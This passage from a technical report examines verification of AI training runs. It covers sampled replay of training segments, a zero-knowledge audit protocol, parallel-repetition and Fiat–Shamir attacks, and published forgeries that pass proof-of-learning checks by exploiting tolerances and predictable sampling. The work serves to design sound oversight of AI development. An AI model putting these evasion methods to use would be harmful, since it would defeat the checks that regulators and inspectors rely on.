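A replay that gives the wrong result is harder to judge. Cankaya treats this case separately from missing data because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and recommends investigating it under a procedure both sides have agreed on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hardware would silently corrupt roughly 100 to 1,000 calculations while training a model with 405 billion parameters. If the verifier samples 1% of the steps in an honest run, the sample will contain one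 to ten of these errors on average. A verifier that treats every mismatch as cheating would therefore reject most honest runs, while one that readily blames hardware would let a prover disguise forgeries as faults. The researchers list telling forgeries from faults as an open problem.

### The Peigné–Nguyen–Wang protocol

The protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. It is meant to show that a sample of the computation was correct without revealing the model or its data.

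Before training, the prover publishes a hash that fixes the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights, and the verifier publishes a commitment to its seed. The verifier also picks random examples from the dataset. The prover runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.

During training, the prover adds each step to the chain of hashes. Devices on the cables between servers, called network taps, independently record a short tag for the traffic they see. With H for the hash function, each new link is

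anchor_t = H(anchor_{t−1}, C_t, h_t, t)

where C_t is the root of the tensors at step t and h_t is the traffic tag. (The full formula also includes a fixed label.) The tags make it harder to invent records of computation that never took place, although the taps cannot see traffic between chips inside one server.

When training ends, the verifier signs the last link and reveals the seed. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The prover reruns the sampled steps from its stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the results match the commitments but reveals nothing else about them. The proof covers 4,605 random entries in each matrix multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20.

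The researchers bound the probability that a false record passes by adding up the probabilities of the ways it could pass. In the table, T is the number of steps in the run, and n is the number of large operations in each layer. The verifier samples k_s steps, k_l layers in each of those steps, and k_e entries in each operation. The corrupted shares of steps, layers and entries are a_s, a_l and a_e.

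| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| T · ε_bind | The prover finds a second set of data that fits a hash it has already published |
| k_s · (1 − a_l)^k_l | The draw hits a corrupted step, but the sampled layers are all genuine |
| k_s · k_l · n · (1 − a_e)^k_e | The draw hits a corrupted layer, but the sampled entries are all correct |
| (1 − a_s)^k_s | The draw misses every corrupted step |
| (1 + k_s) · ε_proof | The proof system accepts a false statement |
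| ε_predict + ε_switch | The prover works out the seed from its commitment, or the verifier manages to change it |
| ε_PRF + ε_sig | The pseudorandom draw differs detectably from a truly random one, or somebody forges the verifier's signature |

For 1,000 sampled steps and 1% of steps corrupted, the researchers identify the fourth term, 0.99^1,000, as the largest. It is about 4.3 × 10^−5, or one chance in 23,000, which is the usual estimate for random checks. The cryptography closes off other ways to cheat, but it does not make the sample more likely to hit a forgery. If the components are sound, the error probability it adds is tiny by comparison.

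The figure also depends on thorough checks within each sampled step. Suppose the prover corrupts half the layers of a step and the verifier samples 20 layers. The second term is then 1,000 × 0.5^20, or about 0.00095, which is 22 times as large as the fourth. This term overstates the risk because it adds the chances of a miss across all the sampled steps, while the prover escapes only if the verifier misses every corrupted step in the sample. The verifier can eliminate the term by checking every layer.

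Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. A thousand of these proofs would cost $14 million, on top of a training budget of $100 million. They also describe a $326,000 audit, but it includes only ten full-step proofs and consists mostly of checks on single operations. They chose that mix to cover different kinds of cheating and did not derive it from the bound, so the 4.3 × 10^−5 figure does not apply to it.

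The researchers claim privacy only for proofs that run one after another within a single audit. They explicitly make no general claim of security for proofs that run concurrently or share their cryptographic setup. This is a significant gap for a large audit, where the prover would want to run many proofs at once. Running a thousand seven-hour proofs in sequence on the same 1,024 GPUs would take about 290 days.

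The protocol is a design, and its costs are mostly estimates. When the researchers published it, nobody had demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. They call this the riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

### One draw at the end or many during training

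Drawing the sample once, after training, is the simplest to analyze, but the prover must then be able to open any step of the run. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would require 81 petabytes (81 million GB).

If its training is exactly reproducible, the prover can save fewer copies and recompute the steps between them, which takes less storage but more computation. The table covers the case where the verifier samples 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, and the prover restarts from the nearest earlier copy and runs to the last sampled step before the next copy.

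| Interval between copies | Storage for weights | Share of training the prover must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 81 petabytes | 1% |
| 10 steps | 8.1 petabytes | 5% |
| 100 steps | 810 terabytes | 37% |
| 1,000 steps | 81 terabytes | 90% |

With a copy every 1,000 steps, answering the verifier would take almost as much computation as the original training. Saving the optimizer's state too would make each copy five times as large if that state consists of two 32-bit running averages for each weight, as is common.

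Rolling draws avoid this trade-off. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a variant that divides the run into windows. With windows of 100 steps, for example, the prover would need about 81 terabytes for the weights, however long the run lasted. The verifier publishes a new seed commitment before each window, or both sides agree in advance on a beacon value. At the end of the window, a signed certificate fixes the record, the sampling rule and the deadlines. The seed becomes public only after that. The prover must answer before the deadline and before it deletes the data. If a proof takes longer than the window, the prover must keep the data for the sampled steps until the proof is finished.

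Every window needs its own seed. If the verifier used one seed for the whole run, revealing it for the first window would also reveal all later draws.

The researchers caution that their error bound does not carry over to this variant, because the sampling and seed terms would have to be recalculated window by window. The sampling term is easy to work out when a verifier divides 100,000 steps into 1,000 windows of 100 and checks one random step in each. A prover that corrupts 1,000 steps does best by putting one in every window, since crowding several into one window makes that window's check more likely to find a corrupted step. It then escapes detection with probability 0.99^1,000, the same 4.3 × 10^−5 as before. The seed terms now occur once per window, so there are a thousand times as many to add up, but their sum remains negligible if the commitments are secure.

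Windows also expose cheating while there is still time to stop the run. A draw at the end can expose a forbidden model only after it exists, when the prover may already have copied it. However, a complete record lets the verifier re-examine it later, which Cankaya values because a cheater would have to anticipate analysis software that does not exist yet.

For the largest models, storage costs are a reason to use windows with independent draws. A prover could still keep occasional checkpoints for later inspection, but the verifier would have to finish its random checks before the data between checkpoints was deleted.

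## Putting many questions to the prover at once

When the record is final before the draw, the chance of escape can be calculated by counting. Other checks give the prover more freedom because it chooses its answers after seeing the questions. For example, an inspector might ask a follow-up question that depends on an earlier answer, set a test whose solution only the inspector knows, or question two data centers separately and compare their answers. If many questions arrive at once, the prover can plan all its answers together.

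Cryptographers call this parallel repetition. The verifier runs k copies of a check at the same time, picks the questions for each copy independently, and accepts only if every copy passes. Suppose no cheater can pass a single copy with probability above e, the check's soundness error. Ideally, no cheater could then pass all k copies with probability above e^k. With e at 1/2 and ten copies, a cheater would then get through at most about once in a thousand attempts.

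Asking independent questions does not guarantee this result. A cheater can coordinate its answers across the copies, so passing one copy may not be independent of passing another, as Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*. If the cheater fails every copy on the same occasions, it passes all of them together as often as it passes one.

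The verifier can avoid the problem by running the copies one after another, so that the cheater must finish each copy before it sees the next question. Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021) note in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* that this reduces the error in most settings but requires more rounds of communication. In an inspection, each extra round could mean another visit or another long wait for a computation.

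### Feige's game

In 1991 Uri Feige described a game in which adding a second simultaneous round gives no extra protection. Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025) analyze it in *Guess your neighbor's input*. Two players, Alice and Bob, cooperate against a referee. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the game. The referee sends a random bit x to Alice and another random bit y to Bob, and each player answers 0, 1 or "pass". They win if exactly one of them passes and the other correctly names the passing player's bit. Feige called the game "non-interactive agreement", as Dinur and Steurer (2013) mention in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, because the players must agree on whose bit to name without talking.

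If Alice always passes and Bob always answers 0, they win whenever x is 0, which is half the time. To see that no strategy does better, it is enough to consider strategies in which each player's bit determines that player's answer. Random choices cannot help, because a randomized strategy only averages over fixed ones, and the best of those does at least as well as the average. There are two cases:

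- One player, say Alice, passes on one of her bits and names a bit on the other. Whatever Bob does with a given y, exactly one of Alice's two bits then leads to the required combination of one pass and one guess. The players can therefore win on at most two of the four equally likely pairs of bits.
- Each player either always passes or always guesses. They can win only if one always passes and the other always guesses. The guesser's own bit carries no information about the other player's bit, so the guess is right half the time.

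Now the referee plays two rounds at once. Alice receives x1 and x2, Bob receives y1 and y2, and they must win both rounds. If the rounds were independent, their best chance would be 1/4. Feige's strategy does better:

| Round | Alice answers | Bob answers | They win the round if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | y2 | y2 = x1 |
| 2 | x1 | pass | x1 = y2 |

In round 1, Bob has to name x1, and he guesses that it equals his own second bit, y2. In round 2, Alice has to name y2, and she guesses that it equals her own first bit, x1. Both guesses are right exactly when x1 = y2, so the players win both rounds with probability 1/2 and otherwise lose both. No strategy can beat 1/2, because winning both rounds requires winning round 1, and the bits from round 2 carry no information about that round.

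Neither player learns anything about the other's bits, and each round on its own is as hard as before. The players only coordinate so that they lose both rounds or neither. If the referee waited for the round 1 answers before sending the round 2 bits, Bob would have to answer round 1 without knowing y2, and the chance of winning both rounds would fall to 1/4.

More rounds do eventually help. Schmidt and colleagues show that the best chance of winning k simultaneous rounds is 2^(−k/2) when k is even. Ten rounds therefore leave a chance of 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 1,024, and the referee needs twice as many rounds as it would if the chance halved with each round. They also confirmed by exhaustive computer search that the best chance for three rounds is 5/16. The strategy that achieves this wins the first two rounds less often than it could, but whenever it wins both, it also wins the third.

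### Raz's theorem and the ideal rate

Researchers had conjectured that the ideal rate holds for every two-player game. Lance Fortnow found the first counterexample, and Feige's game followed. In 1998 Ran Raz published a proof of a weaker result. If the players cannot win a single round with certainty, their chance of winning k simultaneous rounds falls exponentially as k grows.

Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified Raz's proof and derived an explicit bound. If v is the players' best chance in one round, and A and B are the numbers of possible answers for Alice and Bob, their chance of winning all k rounds is at most

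(1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(k / log₂(A·B))

This guarantee can be very weak. In Feige's game, v is 1/2 and each player has three possible answers, so the formula requires about 700,000 rounds to bring the players' chance of winning every round below 1%. Actually, 14 rounds are enough, and seven would be enough if the chance halved with each round. Holenstein did not try to optimize the constant 6,000, but even a much better constant would leave a large gap. The theorem shows that repetition eventually works, but it is little help in choosing a sample size.

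The bound also weakens as the answers get longer, because its exponent is k divided by log₂(A·B), the total length of the two answers in bits. If two sites each returned a one-megabyte report, the exponent would be k divided by 16 million. Some dependence on answer length is unavoidable. Holenstein cites games by Feige and Oleg Verbitsky in which the players win a single round at most 3/4 of the time, yet have at least a 1/8 chance of winning every round even when the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the length of the answers.

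Raz later found that the ideal rate can also fail badly when the players rarely lose a single round, a result Kempe and Regev (2009) describe in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*. For any n, there is a game that the players lose with probability 1/(2n), yet their chance of winning all of n² simultaneous rounds stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is. With n = 100, they lose a single round 0.5% of the time, and at the ideal rate their chance of winning all 10,000 rounds would be only about 2 × 10^−22. The number of rounds needed to catch the players can therefore grow with the square of 1/(1 − v), rather than in proportion to 1/(1 − v) as the ideal rate would imply.

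### One prover with all the questions

A company that answers for all its chips and staff is a single prover and can coordinate its answers openly. With a single prover, the effect of repetition depends on the prover's computing power and on what the verifier keeps secret.

An interactive proof is a protocol whose error bound holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Parallel repetition reduces its error at the ideal rate, to e^k. An interactive argument is secure only against cheaters with realistic limits on their computing power. Training checks that rely on hash commitments are interactive arguments, because a cheater with unlimited computing power could find two records with the same hash.

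To prove that repetition works, cryptographers usually show how to turn a successful cheater against many copies into a successful cheater against one. Suppose a program passes all k copies with probability greater than e^k. To cheat in a single check, a prover runs this program, connects the real verifier to one of the copies, and simulates the other k − 1 verifiers. At each stage the prover tries out continuations and keeps an answer only if it seems likely to lead to success in every copy. If this works well enough, the prover passes the real verifier's check with probability greater than e, which contradicts the definition of e.

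To try out continuations, a cheater needs to produce plausible future messages from the real verifier. A cheater with unlimited computing power can always work these out. If the verifier only tosses coins and announces the results, any cheater can produce them by tossing coins too. But if the verifier's later messages all depend on a secret it chose at the start, a cheater with limited computing power may be unable to imitate them. The proof then fails, and in some protocols the protection against cheating fails too.

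Berman and colleagues list two kinds of argument for which repetition achieves the ideal rate, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography:

- **Public-coin arguments**, in which every message from the verifier consists of openly announced random choices. They can have many rounds. The questions in different copies need not even be fully independent, since Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass showed that a verifier can save randomness by carefully correlating them.
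- **Three-message arguments**, in which the prover sends a message, the verifier asks a question and the prover answers. The verifier may keep secrets here, because it never sends a second message that the cheater could reuse in another copy.

### Protocols that repetition does not strengthen

In 1997 Mihir Bellare, Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor showed that one more message can be enough to defeat parallel repetition. Their protocol lets a prover demonstrate that it holds the secret key to an encryption system. Berman and colleagues write out the general version, which takes a simple form when the verifier plans to run two copies:

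1. The verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it with the public key, and sends the resulting ciphertext B.
2. The prover replies with a ciphertext C, which must differ from B.
3. The verifier reveals b and the random number it used in the encryption.
4. The prover reveals the bit inside C and its own random number. The verifier accepts if that bit equals b.

An honest prover decrypts B with its secret key, encrypts the same bit again, and always passes. A cheater without the key has to guess b in step 2 and passes half the time. This relies on an encryption system in which nobody without the key can turn B into a different ciphertext for the same bit.

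The verifier runs two copies at once, sending B1 in copy 1 and B2 in copy 2. The cheater answers with B2 in copy 1 and B1 in copy 2. It cannot read either message, but in step 3 the verifier reveals the contents of both, and the cheater uses what it learned in each copy to complete the other. The two copies pass or fail together, as in Feige's game. They pass if the two hidden bits are equal, which happens half the time.

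The general version works for any chosen number of copies, k. In each copy, the prover must send k − 1 ciphertexts whose hidden bits have an odd sum if b is 1 and an even sum if b is 0. The cheater fills each copy with the verifier's ciphertexts from all the others. Every copy passes if the sum of all k hidden bits is even, so the chance of escape is still 1/2, however large k is.

This protocol has to be designed for a particular k, so it leaves open whether enough repetitions would always work. Krzysztof Pietrzak and Douglas Wikström showed that they would not, by constructing a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a fixed constant under any polynomial number of repetitions, which in practice means any number a verifier could feasibly run. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The protocols were deliberately built to fail, so they do not show that a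 typical audit would fail in this way, but they do rule out a general theorem that repetition reduces error for arguments in which the verifier keeps secrets over several rounds.

### Repairing the protocol

Iftach Haitner found a fix that works for any interactive argument. In each of the m rounds, the verifier decides independently for each copy whether to stop and accept it, which it does with probability 1/m. This makes a single copy somewhat weaker, since a cheater that originally failed with probability at least ε may now fail with a probability as low as ε/4. But the error of many copies together falls exponentially as copies are added.

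The repair works because the cheater can no longer be sure of receiving the messages it wants to reuse. The protocol of Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor has two rounds, so the verifier stops each copy with probability 1/2 in each round. The cheater can replace the copies that stop in the first round with ciphertexts of its own. If any remaining copy stops before the verifier reveals its hidden bit, the cheater cannot complete the others. Berman and colleagues estimate that the attack then succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/4), or about one in 33 million for 100 copies.

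Ignoring constant factors, Haitner's original analysis gave an error of (1 − ε)^(εk/m⁴). Berman and colleagues improved this to (1 − ε)^(k/m) and proved that random termination cannot do much better. For a four-round protocol with ε = 1/2, again ignoring constants, reducing the error to 1% would take about 3,400 copies under Haitner's bound, 27 under the newer one, and seven at the ideal rate.

Another repair, introduced by Kai-Min Chung and Feng-Hao Liu in 2010, achieves the ideal rate. The verifier encrypts each of its messages under a fresh key, and the prover computes its answers with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A cheating prover then cannot read the verifier's messages in one copy and use them in another. Berman and colleagues consider the method highly impractical because the prover has to carry out every elementary operation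 under encryption. Applying it to the heavy computations of model training would be especially demanding.

### Cheaters with quantum computers

The usual proofs repeatedly return a cheating program to an earlier state to try different continuations. This is generally impossible with a quantum computer, because reading its output can disturb its state. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, proved that repetition still works against quantum cheaters for public-coin and three-message arguments, but their bound on the chance of successful cheating falls more slowly. For a public-coin protocol with m messages, it falls exponentially in k/m² instead of k.

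In September 2026, Brakerski and colleagues proved that any argument run under homomorphic encryption reaches the ideal rate even against quantum cheaters. In both papers, the verifier uses ordinary messages. If the messages are quantum too, repetition can make cheating easier. In *Quantum interaction can superactivate cheating under parallel repetition*, Bhattacharyya, Mančinska and Zhao (2026) constructed a game that two players without shared entanglement sometimes lose when they play one copy but can always win when they play two or more at once.

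The results of Huang and Kalai and of Brakerski and colleagues also cover a verifier that tolerates some failures, which matters if faulty hardware can make an honest prover fail. Under homomorphic encryption, the cheater's chance of passing at least t of k copies is no higher than if it passed each one independently with probability e. With e = 1/2 and 20 copies, a verifier that requires every copy to pass accepts a cheater at most about once in a million attempts. If the verifier allows two failures, this limit rises to about once in 5,000.

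### Splitting the effort when a hash chooses the questions

The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets a prover run a public-coin protocol without a live verifier by computing each question from a hash of the messages so far. As with a sample chosen by hashing the record's root, a cheater can retry in private until the hash gives questions it can answer. If the protocol has several rounds of questions, the cheater can also divide the retries among the rounds.

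Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha demonstrated the effect on MQDSS, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard. A forger has to pass 135 parallel copies of an identification protocol. In each copy, the forger faces a question drawn from 31 possibilities and then one drawn from two, and can pass by guessing either question correctly. The chance of passing one copy is 1/31 + 30/31 × 1/2, or about 51.6%. The chance of passing all 135 at once is about 2^−129, which seemed to give the intended 128 bits of security.

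*Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0* (Kales and Zaverucha, 2019) splits the forger's work into two stages. The forger first changes a random value in the signature until at least 41 of the 135 copies receive the 31-valued question it guessed. On average, only four or five would match by luck. The forger keeps this result and then varies its next message until the two-valued questions in the other 94 copies all match its guesses. It doesn't have to succeed in both stages on the same attempt, so the numbers of attempts for the two stages add instead of multiplying. The total is about 2^95 hash computations, roughly eight billion times fewer than 2^128.

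Kales and Zaverucha tested the attack on a version with 40 copies, which should have had about 38 bits of security. Ten forgeries took an average of about 2^28 hash computations each, a thousandth of the intended number, and each finished within 12 minutes on a desktop computer. They estimated that the full scheme would need 184 copies instead of 135 to restore its original security level. The designers of MQDSS confirmed the attack. They had a valid security proof, but its guarantee was weaker than the security level they had assumed when choosing the number of copies. They had attributed part of that gap to the proof technique, but it corresponded to a real attack. Kales and Zaverucha generalized the method to other schemes with the same structure in *An Attack on Some Signature Schemes Constructed From Five-Pass Identification Schemes* (2020).

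Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, calculated the loss for a broad class of protocols. Suppose that a protocol has μ rounds of questions and that the cheater can compute Q hashes. Without parallel repetition, the hash increases the bound on the cheater's chance of success by a factor of at most Q + 1. With t parallel copies, where t is at least μ, an attack exists that increases the cheater's chance by a factor of about

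½ · Q^μ / μ^(μ + t)

With two rounds of questions, 20 copies and 2^40 hashes (about a trillion), this factor is 2^57, while the limit without parallel repetition is about 2^40. A designer who allows only for the smaller factor would underestimate the cheater's chance of success about 130,000-fold. A live verifier or a public randomness beacon prevents this attack if it supplies a new random value in every round, after the prover has committed to its previous answers.

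### Which results apply to training checks

These theorems are about abstract protocols. The table below matches them to training checks based on how each check works, but this matching is an inference that the cryptographic papers do not prove.

| Training check | Closest abstract protocol | Effect of running k copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying k segments of one committed record | None needed, because the answers are final before the draw | Counting gives the chance of escape |
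| Follow-up questions that a public random source selects | Public-coin argument | The error falls to e^k |
| Secret tests that the prover answers once, with nothing revealed until all answers are in | Three-message argument | The error falls to e^k |
| Secret tests followed by hints, disclosures or further secret questions | Argument with four or more messages and a verifier that keeps secrets | The error may not fall at all |
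| Two isolated sites that inspectors question separately | Two-player game | The error falls exponentially, but perhaps very slowly |
| Several rounds of questions computed from hashes | Fiat–Shamir transformation of a repeated protocol | The verifier needs extra copies to offset the split attack |

Counting is also enough for follow-up questions about other parts of the committed record. A repetition theorem is needed when the prover has to produce something new, such as the result of a fresh computation or an explanation of a mismatch.

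An inspector who chooses follow-up questions using a public random source, or a published rule based on earlier answers, gives the prover nothing it could not simulate itself. But questions based on confidential intelligence may reveal information that helps the prover elsewhere.

Secret tests are riskiest when the inspector reveals part of a solution in one copy of a test while other copies are still open. For example, inspectors might give several data centers related computing tasks with known results, then show one center the correct result and ask it to explain its error. If the same company runs all the centers, it can pass that result to a center that has not yet answered. The inspectors can prevent this by collecting every final answer before revealing anything. If the questions have to build on one another, the inspectors can run the tests in sequence or end some at random, as Haitner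 proposed.

Questioning sites separately makes sense only if they cannot communicate, since otherwise they act as a single prover. Even perfectly isolated sites can coordinate as the players do in Feige's game, without exchanging messages. Raz's theorem limits how much this coordination can help them, but it covers only two players, so it does not apply to an inspection of a dozen sites. A simpler solution is to have every site commit to its records before the inspectors choose their questions. The chance of catching cheating can then be calculated by counting how many records are false and how many are checked.

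A verifier can also do without a repetition theorem by using checks that are each very strong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take this approach with their zero-knowledge proofs, adding up the errors of the separate proofs. The chance that at least one false proof passes cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, however correlated the proofs are. A thousand proofs with an error of 2^−100 each therefore have a combined error of at most about 2^−90.

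All the repetition theorems assume that a single check has a proven soundness error e below 1. The closer e is to 1, the more copies the verifier needs. Even at the ideal rate of e^k for k copies, an error of 0.999 requires about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance of detection. If some cheater can always pass a single check, e is 1 and repetition doesn't help. Testing a check against known attacks does not establish e, because an untried attack may succeed more often. Proof-of-learning replay has no proven bound on e below 1, so these theorems give no detection probability for it, however many segments the verifier replays.

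## Testing whether replay catches a forged segment

The third assumption behind the detection formulas is that a forged segment fails when the verifier replays it. If the prover can make every forged segment pass, a thousand checks detect no more than one. Researchers have built such forgeries against proof-of-learning since 2021, and their proposed repairs differ greatly in how much they establish.

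### Why replay needs a tolerance

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts, and different chips and software combine the parts in different orders. An honest replay therefore often produces weights slightly different from the declared ones.

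The verifier has to choose a tolerance that accepts these differences and rejects forgeries. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. There is also a largest tolerance that keeps forged updates within the share the verifier is willing to let through. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both goals. Calculating these two limits requires knowing how forgers behave and how rounding errors behave throughout the run, which depends on the prover's chips and software. Nobody has a reliable model of either.

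The original scheme used one fixed tolerance for the whole run. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and an honest segment moves the weights by 100. The replay must then land within 1% of the distance traveled, which is a strict test. But if a forged segment moves the weights by only 0.4, and its replay also moves them by 0.4, the two results are at most 0.8 apart, even if the moves point in opposite directions, so the segment passes. A prover who can keep all its forged segments this small will pass every check.

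Longer segments make the problem worse because rounding errors build up from step to step, so the verifier needs a larger tolerance to accept honest work. *OVIG* measures how far an attacker who knows the tolerance can exploit it. The attacker changes each update as much as the tolerance allows, trying to switch the model's answers on 100 chosen examples. These examples were easy targets because the model's top two answers were nearly tied. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against a tolerance based on the distance between weights.

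| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

For the language model, the same kind of check gave complete protection when segments were one step long and none when they were 2,000 steps long. But single-step segments need a lot of storage, because the prover must keep a checkpoint for every step. In *OVIG*'s example of a million-step run that adjusts only 25 million weights, the checkpoints take up about 100 terabytes, compared with 50 gigabytes for segments of 2,000 steps.

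### Forgeries that pass every replay

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who holds a finished model and its training data would need at least as much computing as the owner to produce a record that passes. They had experimental support but no proof. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that this claim was false. Their forger knows the final weights, the model's design and the training settings, and can alter the training data. It does not know the original run's starting weights, batches or random numbers.

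The simplest forgery failed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, its replay error was 28% of the distance between two independently trained models, compared with 3% for an honest record. Improved versions that exploited the tolerance had smaller replay errors than honest records by all four distance measures the original scheme allows. A verifier therefore could not tighten a fixed tolerance enough to reject these forgeries without also rejecting honest records.

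Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They averaged five repetitions and reported which lengths of forged record both passed and took less time than honest training, but gave no success rate. If forging time is proportional to the length of the record, the shortest successful forgeries took about 17% of the honest training time on CIFAR-10, 38% on CIFAR-100 and 3% on the ImageNet subset.

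These savings depended on declaring a shorter run. The honest CIFAR-10 run had 78,000 steps, and the best forgery took less compute than honest training only if it declared fewer than about 6,000. At that rate, forging a full-length record would have taken about 13 times as much compute as honest training. A rule that fixed the number of steps would therefore have removed a thief's incentive to forge, but not necessarily that of a state determined to hide a forbidden run.

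Fang and colleagues, who include all seven designers of the original scheme, removed this burden. They found that the earlier attack relied on segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between independent models. On CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working when they cut both by a factor of ten. The verifier should set these values, so it could have blocked that attack by choosing shorter segments.

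Their own forgery has no such restriction. The forger knows the final weights, the model's design, the tolerance and the rule for choosing segments, but needs neither the training data nor any other information about the original run. The failed assumption was that a single fixed tolerance can separate training from an imitation of it.

Fang and colleagues tested the forgery with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, against a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between independent models. The verifier replayed every update in the record, and the errors stayed far below the tolerance. Forging a segment involves no training and takes at most as much computing as running the model forward once, while each step of honest training takes about three times as much. For a segment of 100 steps, the forger therefore does at most a three-hundredth of the honest work. The method guarantees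 that every forged segment falls within a fixed tolerance.

Other researchers tried to avoid replay by checking statistics of the saved checkpoints, such as how far the weights move between them. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang et al., 2025) broke one such scheme, whose designers had assumed that a forger has only a small share of the training data and does not know the starting weights. The paper's forger has the final model, all the data, the training procedure and the random seed. This forger resembles a prover hiding a rule violation much more closely than the forgers in the earlier studies do.

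The paper reports one comparison, using a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a checkpoint every five epochs. The honest and forged records scored the same on five of the scheme's six measures. On the other, the largest change between checkpoints, the honest record should have the smaller value under the scheme, but it scored 0.021 and the forged one scored 0.019. This counterexample shows that the measures cannot reliably identify the honest record, but a single comparison does not show how often they fail. The paper argues that forging can always be made to take less computation than honest training, but does not measure how much less.

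Chang and colleagues propose a replacement in which the verifier uses the checkpoints to reconstruct artificial training data, trains new models on that data and tests them on real images. They compared honest records with seven forgeries made by four methods, across three network designs and two datasets. With the largest artificial datasets, models from the honest record were 7% to 41% more accurate, in relative terms, than those from the best forgery. With smaller artificial datasets, a forgery sometimes produced more accurate models than the honest record.

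The method also picks the best of several competing records. That suits an ownership dispute, but an inspector who suspects a company of breaking the rules has only that company's record. The forgeries in the tests did not target the new method, and the researchers leave a strict proof of its security to future work.

### Choosing segments the forger can predict

In the original scheme, the verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch. This would be a weakness even if replay were perfect, because the prover can predict which segments the verifier will choose.

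Fang and colleagues tested whether a verifier that replays five updates per epoch would catch a forged segment. The forger knew that number, computed five genuine updates per epoch and fabricated the rest. On both datasets, the verifier chose only genuine updates to replay and missed the forgery. It would have caught the forgery if it had replayed more updates than the forger expected.

A random draw removes this advantage. Suppose only five of an epoch's 39 segments are genuine. A verifier that replays the five largest may never see a forgery, while one that picks five at random misses every forged segment once in 575,757 epochs on average.

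Cheaters can learn what to avoid from any fixed definition of a suspicious update. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* compares this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Fang and colleagues considered a more ambitious solution, which is to check a "representative" subset of updates that is certain to contain an invalid update if the full record does. Checking that subset would be as reliable as checking the whole run, but nobody knows how to find such a subset for neural-network training.

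### Comparing the direction of training

Fang and colleagues' partial repair scales the tolerance to the size of the move. If g is the declared change in the weights over a segment and g′ is the change the verifier obtains by replaying it, the segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where the double bars stand for length and α is a number the verifier chooses. Tiny moves now face a tiny tolerance. With α = 1, the two moves must point within 60 degrees of each other, and neither can be twice as long as the other.

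In the team's experiments, this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but 60 degrees leaves a prover considerable room to steer the weights. A smaller α would leave less room but reject more honest replays. A relative tolerance can also accept a segment that is only partly genuine, as happened once in the SciCheck trials. Fang and colleagues did not prove the rule secure, and they left open whether a forger could get past even the best possible tolerance.

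*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. After replaying a segment, the verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at both the declared final weights and its own. It measures how the two gradients differ for individual weights, in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient, and checks 23 points in the distribution of these differences, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. A large change to a few weights would show up at the upper end of this distribution, even though a single overall distance might miss it.

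*OVIG* derives its limits from honest training replayed on ten chip models, then triples them for safety. The attacker described above knew these limits but could not switch any of the 100 chosen answers in any of the three models, even with segments of 2,000 steps. With no check in place, the attacker switched 86% of the answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in the other two models.

This is the strongest published test of a tolerance against an attacker who adapts to it, but it covers only one family of attacks. If the attempts are independent, 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The attacker altered only 100 training steps, so the experiment did not test whether tiny permitted changes could add up over a long run. *OVIG* also excludes attacks on the optimizer's state and changes that do not show up in the gradients.

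The protocol was designed for a customer who outsources training and fixes the data, starting weights and settings beforehand. A developer accused of breaking a rule has usually chosen all of these itself. An inspector would need separate rules about which choices are acceptable, since a gradient check can only test whether the developer followed those choices.

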